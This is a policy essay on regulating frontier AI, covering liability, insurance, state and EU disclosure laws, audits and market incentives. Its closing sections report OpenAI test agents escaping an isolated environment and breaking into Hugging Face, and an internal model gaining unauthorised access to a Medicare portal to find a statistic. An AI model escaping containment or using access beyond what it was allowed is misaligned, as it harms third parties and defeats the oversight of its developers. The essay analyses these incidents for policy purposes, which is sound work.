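Two of these examples are rules about uses, so the danger of writing the wrong categories into law applies to use-based regulation as much as to rules on development. That danger is a reason to draft both kinds of rules flexibly.

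Thierer adds that rules accumulate. American regulators first protected communications monopolies and then wrote more rules to restrain them. In 2023 the FCC was still issuing more rules than any other independent federal agency. But some rules are later lifted, such as the controls on encryption software that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). The US government restricted exports of the software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible.

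In testimony to a House subcommittee, Frazier (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Texas, urged states to use sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, and to review whether their laws had worked. Sunset clauses would meet much of Thierer's objection, as long as legislators did not renew laws out of habit.

Early rules can even speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2000 US law that helped online commerce grow by making electronic signatures valid. Drone use also rose quickly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016. Waiting can let harmful practices become established. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators were too slow with social media, where rivals pushed one another towards feeds full of recommendations and researchers still dispute how much harm resulted.

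### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's main proposal is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would put less effort into keeping powerful models away from criminals and more into strengthening the targets they might attack. They would rely on email filters, browser warnings and staff training against phishing. A would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps.

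Supporters of regulating uses and harms cite cybersecurity as a precedent. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and issued fixes faster, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. For years companies have used fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software far more unusual inputs than a human could. Attackers can download the same tools, but defenders benefit more from them because they know their own systems better.

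Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models. Controls on nuclear weapons are at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that capable adversaries can match frontier models within months. As training gets cheaper, a government would have to monitor more and more people to enforce a ban. Restricting AI to a few models would also mean that one flaw could affect everyone who relied on them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

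They would demand a stronger justification the more a measure acts on predicted harm, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The directive of 12 June seems to have done all three. A licensing law passed by Congress would do only the first two, so it would be easier to defend under this test, though still hard.

Advocates of licensing usually justify it by citing the probability of a catastrophe, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of that probability as ungrounded. They call a catastrophic loss of control "speculative" because the true risk may be zero, and they argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a fair criticism of the danger that Gan's model assumes. But an unknown risk could still be large, and the people exposed to it have not consented to it.

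They are optimistic about control because of how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a system that misread its instructions would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The Hugging Face breach is evidence against relying on this, since the harm came during testing, when developers are supposed to find such faults. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes a more general objection. Its author accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

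Resilience also depends on defenders keeping up. An attacker can use a new model the day it appears, whereas a hospital must first find the money, test the software and train its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this difference and list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended. Slow adoption makes them less worried about jobs, but it also weakens defense. They accept that limits on access might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their position therefore allows a brief delay, but not a permanent licensing system.

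### Existing law and liability

Under use-based regulation, courts and prosecutors handle much of the enforcement. Perault points out that laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade contain no exception for AI. Prosecutors might need technical training, and agencies might need more money, but neither requires a new law on how developers build models.

Developers have less reason to be careful when they pay a smaller share of the damages, and the investment firm a16z would keep that share small. Its paper *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* recommends that courts presume the user responsible for what a model produces on request, unless the developer is clearly at fault. It also suggests that legislators consider capping damages and setting a deadline for lawsuits, running from the product's release. Each defendant would pay only for its own share of the fault, even if the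 others could not pay theirs.

Suppose a hacker with $1 million uses a model to cause $400 million of damage, and a court finds the developer 10% at fault. Under the firm's rule, the developer pays $40 million, the hacker pays $1 million, and the victims bear the other $359 million. Under the alternative, joint and several liability, the developer would pay the $399 million that the hacker could not.

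The firm's rule protects a start-up that was only slightly to blame, but it also gives the party best able to improve the safeguards less reason to do so. The a16z guide replies that a developer held liable for all the damage would make its model refuse broad categories of requests, depriving honest users of a valuable tool. The right division of liability depends on how much harm a developer can prevent without making the product much worse, which will vary by danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also see limits to liability, because victims may struggle to prove what caused their loss and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

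### When the damage exceeds a company's assets

Advocates of binding control point out that a bankrupt company cannot pay for all the damage it causes. This is the limited-assets problem, and lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". For example, a start-up worth $2 billion might have a new model with a 1% chance of causing $40 billion of damage. A $60 million precaution would halve that chance and prevent $200 million of expected damage, so society would want the company to pay for it. But the company can lose no more than $2 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $10 million. It would therefore keep the $60 million and take the risk.

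Compulsory insurance could change that decision. If the law required the start-up to carry $20 billion of cover, the break-even premium would be $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it, so the company would spend $60 million on the precaution to save $100 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place. Otherwise the company pays the same premium either way and has even less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the damage. Economists call this weaker incentive to be careful moral hazard.

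In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) examines whether frontier developers have too few assets. He tests this against a $20 billion bill because he thinks commercial insurers could not cover much more than that for one company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers AI insurance but did not fund the research.

| Developer | Finances in 2025, from Trout | Could it pay $20 billion? |
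|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets and revenue each in the hundreds of billions | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion, but lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024 | Uncertain; depends on its investors |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion, with Elon Musk's backing | More likely than most start-ups |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion | Perhaps, if it could raise more money |
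| Imbue, Mistral, Scale AI | Valued at about $1 billion to $13 billion | Probably not |

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a lot since then and could probably pay more easily now. The result surprised Trout, who had previously treated limited assets as the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

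The finding applies only to disasters that insurers could cover. A loss of $5 trillion would bankrupt any of these companies, and for a disaster of that size the limited-assets problem returns in full. For insurable catastrophes, Trout thinks other pressures distort developers' decisions more:

- **Competition for market share.** Customers notice frequent errors, such as invented facts, so a company gains by fixing them. Preventing a rare catastrophe attracts few customers, and a start-up that fears falling behind this year will put it off.
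- **Research that benefits rivals.** A company that pays for basic safety research cannot keep all the benefit to itself, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.
- **A shared reputation.** After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the whole US nuclear industry suffered from the backlash. A careless AI developer could likewise ruin public trust in its competitors while bearing only part of the loss.
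- **Overconfidence.** Optimistic founders in a young industry may underrate a disaster that none of them has experienced.

Trout's evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risk includes reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Neither measures how much companies neglect the risk. But much of his diagnosis matches that of advocates of binding control, and it suggests that the threat of lawsuits alone will not make developers careful enough.

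### What insurance could add

An insurer that covers several developers does not compete with them, so it can set the same minimum precautions for all of them, and it gains from safety research that reduces claims at any of them. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures. He expects the government would have to make this insurance compulsory, because existing policies leave catastrophic AI risks largely uncovered. The requirement would apply to catastrophes rather than routine claims, and a developer could not meet it by buying cover from its own subsidiary.

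Trout's model is the nuclear industry. After Three Mile Island, US operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Their mutual insurer requires membership in the institute and uses its inspections when setting premiums. Trout considers this system unusually effective. But the operators already had liability insurance when the accident happened, and it did not prevent the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also revoke an operator's licence, and Trout considers that threat important to the system's success. The example therefore supports combining insurance with public control, but it is little evidence of how insurance would work without that control.

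Insurance also does little to prevent deliberate misuse. A developer can insure against an accident, but a terrorist will not buy a policy, so the prospect of a lower premium is no deterrent. And because a duty to buy insurance before releasing a model would bind developers before anyone has suffered harm, Thierer's followers would have to decide whether they could accept it.

### Whether compensation comes too late

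Critics object that compensation cannot help people who have died, and that no company could pay for the worst disasters. Supporters of liability reply that its purpose is to change behaviour beforehand. It can do so only if companies take a distant liability seriously. Since 1975 US nuclear operators have had to share the cost of any very large accident, but they pay only after it happens. Trout observes that they did not police one another effectively until they had experienced Three Mile Island and begun to pay premiums in advance. This history supports the critics, at least where companies pay nothing for the risk until after the damage.

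Resilience is a better answer to the objection because it can prevent some of the harm, whoever built the model. A hospital that has repaired its software is harder to attack with any model, including a dangerous one from a foreign developer that an American licensing law cannot reach. Screening orders for biological materials helps even against an attacker who uses no AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that controls on developers would delay the damage by a few months at most, and that the damage would be greater if a country had relied on those controls and neglected its other defences.

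A government can restrict a few companies with one order, but resilience requires money from Congress and work by thousands of hospitals, utilities and local agencies. The two authors admit that the US government is bad at this kind of coordination and has done little so far. Resilience has only theoretical advantages over licensing unless that work is done.

Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as early-warning systems and help for defenders, would be useful under any view of AI. Those views conflict over their recommendation to make powerful models widely available, including as open-weight models, so that defenders have them and no single company or government controls them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course if the evidence changed. To change course in time,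 a government would need to know what developers were finding internally, often before they had released anything.

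## The case for disclosure checked by outsiders

Nobody outside the frontier companies knows how dangerous their models are, which is a problem for both positions described so far. Gan's case for slowing down depends on a probability nobody has measured, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of that probability as ungrounded. The developers hold most of the evidence that could narrow the disagreement. Supporters of disclosure conclude that a legislature unsure whether to restrict these companies should first make them disclose that evidence and have outsiders check it.

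### The California Report

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom appointed the expert group that made the fullest case for this view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls the group's approach "trust but verify". The report argues that policymakers should draw on developers' expertise because developers understand their own models best, but that outsiders need some way to confirm what developers claim. The group recommended public disclosure, legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and a system for reporting harms after release, but took no position on any bill.

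The group starts from what an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be useless, and one that waits for proof may act too late. Disclosure reduces both risks and burdens companies fairly little. Officials will learn of a serious danger sooner and know more about what to regulate, and if the danger proves small, the companies will only have written some unnecessary reports.

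Companies volunteered little of this information. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for the risks of their models, 31% for the measures taken against those risks, and 15% for the models' effects once in use.

The group cites the tobacco and energy industries as precedents. By the 1950s researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own studies confirmed it, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The first compulsory warning, in 1966, was only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". A 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Energy companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as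 speculative. In both industries, outsiders who could inspect the internal research might have exposed the gap between what the companies knew and what they told the public.

The group's third case, the early internet, fits the argument less well. In 1988 a graduate student released a worm that compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had been writing openly about weak computer security since at least 1976, so people knew about the flaws but left them in place. A disclosure law would not have changed that.

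Bommasani and colleagues also describe three successes: pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. Seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year in the US, according to the federal road safety agency, without making cars unaffordable. But the government imposed binding standards in all three cases, so while they are good evidence that an industry can thrive under safety rules, they do little to show that disclosure is enough. The cases make most sense together if disclosure is a first stage, from which legislators learn what a later standard should contain. That process can be slow. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the US didn't require belts in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues concede that society has a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

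### One model under California law

California's SB 53, which cites the group's work in its opening findings, took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). For example, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue that has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations would have the law's fullest set of duties.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires this company to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies if so, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The company chooses its own policy on each topic. For example, it must describe a threshold for how much help a model may give to someone making a biological weapon, but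 it can set that threshold wherever it likes.

The company then assesses the model against its own thresholds. The law does not count risks from information that people could already find elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues likewise advise focusing on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

Staff may use the model for months before customers do. If the company assesses the catastrophic risks of that internal use, it must send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The summaries are confidential.

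By the day of release, the company must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results and states how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full version for five years. No official has to approve the report, so the law adds no waiting period.

If something goes wrong, the company has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to notify the Office of Emergency Services. It has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, however. It covers four things:

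- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face breach caused no reported deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would probably count only under the last heading, and only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI itself. The main state law then in force may therefore not have required a report of the breach, even though the breach did more than any other event to prompt calls for a federal law.

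California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, an amount our company earns in less than half an hour. The change in what counts as a violation may matter more. A company now breaks the law if it breaks a promise in its own framework or makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who manage these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it.

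### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter, with annual safety reviews and fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

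The rewritten law resembles California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It still differs from California's law in several ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final law also omits the first draft's whistleblower protections, an omission CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

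Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives the redacted copy, so officials may know less about the company's failings than the auditor does.

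The EU regulates more models and a wider range of harms. Every developer of a general-purpose model above a low size threshold must document the model and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The AI Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find adequate experts. Their deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm, and they must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the authorities within five days. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would more clearly be reportable under the Code than in California.

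| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | Model duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Public safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under the Code; a summary may be enough |
| Outside check | Optional; developer discloses outsiders' role | Optional; developer discloses outsiders' role | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluation under the Code, with two exceptions |
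| Incident notice | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| If there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Sources | California Legislature | Morrison Foerster; CSIS | Illinois General Assembly | CSIS; AI Act, Articles 101 and 113 |

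For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

It is too early to judge the state laws by their enforcement. Only California's was in effect by early December 2026, and incident reports there are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries, with the companies' names removed, starting 1 January 2027.

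### Why California and New York dropped audits

Both states considered requiring outside checks but dropped the idea. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, a few weeks after the California Report appeared, but removed it from the final text. The first version of New York's RAISE also contained one, which was removed after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Similar arguments took place in Europe, where companies complained that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act, and Bengio, who led work on part of the Code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

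Bommasani and colleagues described methods for evaluating AI as "nascent and ad hoc" in 2025, so an auditor would also have had few agreed standards to apply. The EU's Code makes an exception for developers who cannot find adequate experts, which suggests that qualified people were scarce too. But these practical difficulties explain only part of what happened, and industry pressure was probably the larger cause. Checking whether a company kept its promises requires much less new science than judging whether a model is dangerous, and either state could have postponed the duty until the profession had grown.

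Illinois did postpone the audit requirement, by about 18 months from the signing of the law. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed with broad support from both parties, the Daily Herald reported. By then California already required large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, so an audit added less to their duties than it would have in 2025. A company that keeps its promises may even welcome an audit, because it can prove that it does and expose competitors that don't. The Illinois law requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", and for that to mean much, somebody will have to develop such standards for frontier AI before 2028.

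### Keeping a promise and being safe

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. However, the auditor verifies only that the company complies with the law and with its own framework.

A company's framework might commit it to adding safeguards if its model correctly answers more than 60% of a set of expert questions about dangerous pathogens. If the model scores 55%, the company can release it without those safeguards. The company will pass a compliance audit if it ran the test properly, recorded the score honestly and followed its rule. The audit does not determine whether a model that scores 55% is safe to release.

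The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would require both kinds of check. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. The IVO would continually assess whether the developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict the model.

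The bill defines precautions as acceptable when they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an IVO expects a model to bring $30 billion of benefits and a disaster to cost $1 trillion, the model is acceptable when the chance of disaster is below 3%. An IVO that estimates the chance at 1% would approve the precautions and one that estimates 5% would not, and there is no record of past disasters to check either estimate against. A model can also pass this test when its customers get the benefits and other people bear the risk, which is the externality that advocates of binding control want the law to correct.

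An IVO's judgement of risk addresses the question the public cares about, but it is much harder to check than a compliance audit. A government could make these judgements easier to check by requiring IVOs to publish their methods and estimates for others to compare. It could also begin with compliance audits and add judgements of risk as the evidence improves. That order would suit the argument for disclosure, because each year's audits and incident reports would give later assessors more evidence.

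### Federal bills and company proposals

The FRONTIER Act would also strengthen the disclosure duties themselves. The new official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which California leaves to the companies. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long breach could cost about $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

The SAFE AI Act would rely more on the government's own staff. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on 19 November 2026. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with civil penalties for violations, and would place federal evaluators inside the companies. Maloy said that it "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline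 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Unlike a private auditor or an IVO, a federal evaluator has no client to lose. But the sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text, so it is too early to compare the evaluators' powers with those of an IVO in detail.

The companies' own proposals have generally been lighter. In 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency framework as a model for state, federal or international law. It would have required only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. CSIS compared it with eight laws, bills and sets of commitments and found that it was the only one without security measures, such as protection for model weights. In June 2026 Amodei went well beyond the framework by calling for officials to be able to block a release. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, is an internal policy that the company has made public. Laws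 like SB 53 can turn such a policy into enforceable promises, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor would check whether the company keeps them.

### When companies write the standards

Critics object that a company can easily meet a standard it wrote itself. Publishing these standards provides some discipline, since journalists, researchers and customers can compare companies' thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues note that people outside government are often the first to identify harm from a technology. Publication also gives legislators working examples to draw on if they later write a common standard.

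But the current laws also reward vague commitments. If one company promises outside biological testing for every model and misses a single test, it has broken the law, while a competitor that promises only to "consider outside testing where appropriate" has not. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to copy the second. Under SB 53 it could do so at any time, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

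The FRONTIER Act provides for minimum requirements, which would largely remove this incentive because no company could promise less than the minimum. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that New York's new office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act, so the office may be able to move toward such requirements sooner. These rules would bring disclosure closer to binding public control, and opponents of early standards would raise the same objections to both.

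Companies' record on earlier promises gives the critics some support. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found in a 2025 safety index cited by CSIS that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so a firm can no longer hide a lack of serious testing by staying silent. But only a competent outsider would notice if the testing was done badly.

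### When companies pay the auditors

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient with the company that pays. The Illinois law forbids the auditor and the company to have a financial interest in each other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. The lead auditor has to sign the report, which names everyone who worked on it and discloses any conflicts of interest. These rules prevent the crudest forms of bias, but auditors will know that the company can still choose a more lenient auditor the following year.

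The FRONTIER Act would address part of the problem by licensing IVOs. An IVO that misrepresented its findings would break the law, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry. These measures help only if the licensing official is willing to act against a lenient IVO. The insurers that Trout favours have a more direct reason to be strict, because they lose money if they overlook a danger.

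Two California bills from 2025 also deal with the outsiders who do the checking. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get some legal protection against injury claims. This would encourage companies to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, and an injured person would lose part of a claim if the certifier was wrong. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, through which the public could report misconduct. A register would make bad auditors easier to identify, but companies would still choose and pay their auditors.

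A simpler remedy would be for the state to choose the auditor and bill the industry for the cost. Illinois will have a way to collect the money, because from January 2027 it will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering its law. The state would also need staff who could judge the quality of auditors.

### What disclosure does to the race

Even a perfect audit would not limit how fast companies build stronger models. But disclosure could slow the race in some cases, because Fudenberg and Koh found that companies can restrain each other when each soon learns of the other's progress.

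The present laws do little to bring that about. A developer publishes its report when it releases a model, which is when competitors would find out about it anyway. Developers share earlier information, about models in internal use, with state officials in confidence. A law could instead require companies to publish regular measurements of their best internal models. The companies would object that this gave away trade secrets, and competitors might respond to an alarming result by speeding up.

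## Whether companies hold back without a law

The market gives frontier developers some reason to be careful without a law, because business customers pay for safer models and a company that sells an unsafe product can lose customers and its reputation. But customers pay to avoid their own losses, and the best-documented incidents of 2026 arose in OpenAI's internal testing, which served no customer.

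### Why customers pay for safer models

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that rents its model to several competing businesses. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use the model for chatbots that answer customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. This gives the developer a reason to supply one.

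The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each business then negotiates a fee, adds safety training of its own if that pays, and decides how much to sell. Its cost per unit sold is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets the extra cost of accidents. The business adds k training examples and the developer supplies n. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's examples carry over to the business's own task, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as examples accumulate.

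Competition raises safety spending because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. If five businesses sell fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale of 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that each gains 2.3 times as much from cutting its accident costs as the five gain together. If β is also 1, each business's model gets about 50% more safety training than would maximise their joint profits. But having more competitors also leaves each business with fewer sales to protect, so each model gets about 17% less safety training with five businesses than with two.

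The developer has a weaker incentive to train because its training helps every customer at once, but it keeps only the share of the gain it can negotiate. Suppose it gets half, through flat subscription fees, and ρ is one-half, so 10,000 of its examples are worth 100 of a customer's own. As long as the customers also do some training, the developer does only a quarter of the training that would be best for it and its customers combined. The customers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. In Tsoy's model, a moderate minimum standard can therefore raise profits as well as safety, while a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

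Tsoy considers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risk. The analysis counts harm to outsiders only if it costs one of the businesses money, through a fine or a damaged reputation. A travel agency has a reason to pay for a chatbot that gives sound advice, but little reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital. The developer in the main model also faces no liability or loss of reputation. Real developers have reputations to protect, so their record of keeping promises is a better test of whether they hold back without a law.

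### Promises and compliance

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, twenty AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised that, in extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published the safety framework they had promised. This is a poor record, since publishing a document takes little effort. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published theirs.

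The frameworks commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria covering how each company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. The scores were low compared with the practice of older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues say this may be natural in a young field, but they found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) likewise notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks. These studies are therefore better evidence of companies' written commitments than of their conduct.

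The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of whether companies kept their earlier promises, which found uneven compliance. Companies did best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as AI-made, and worst on protecting model weights from theft. This is roughly what one would expect if companies were acting to protect their reputations, because outsiders can look for a watermark but cannot inspect a company's internal security.

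Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it openly removed that promise, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends such revisions in general, comparing early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases unfinished and improves with experience. On this view, changing a framework is normal. But this change removed the obligation to pause in a close race, which is when the racing models predict that a company acting alone will not slow down.

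### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off the safeguards used in its commercial products to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to solve the test. Hugging Face dated the hacking to 9 to 13 July and counted more than 17,600 hostile actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

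Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it on its own systems. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's security staff had separately noticed unusual activity by their models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. They learned of the connection almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that it already had, because the attacker had used them. OpenAI published its first account the next day. The delay described in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) thus seems to have happened mainly because OpenAI had not noticed the connection.

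OpenAI's failure to act on the earlier warnings is harder to excuse. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that an internal team knew by 26 May that models had escaped to the internet. OpenAI let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal system. OpenAI repaired the weakness that caused the crash, but the agents found another and attacked Hugging Face within days. In its report of 26 August, the company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

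A company that cannot see what its agents are doing lacks competence. If it sees them escape and carries on, it may not have wanted to stop, or the people who noticed may not have understood the danger. OpenAI's report does not show which was the case. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists a New York Times article headlined "OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security". If the headline is accurate, the company's unwillingness to act was part of the problem.

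OpenAI became more open about the breach over the following weeks. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about it, according to Fortune (2026). But by 29 July the company had brought in METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour. The nonprofits published a separate assessment the same day as OpenAI's report.

According to the contents page of OpenAI's incident report, the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack. So the company already had suitable safeguards but did not apply them when its own researchers used the models. That is consistent with Tsoy's account of commercial incentives, although the tests required OpenAI to remove some safeguards.

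### The Medicare case

In June an internal OpenAI model had to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It had trouble finding the figure and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI found that the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

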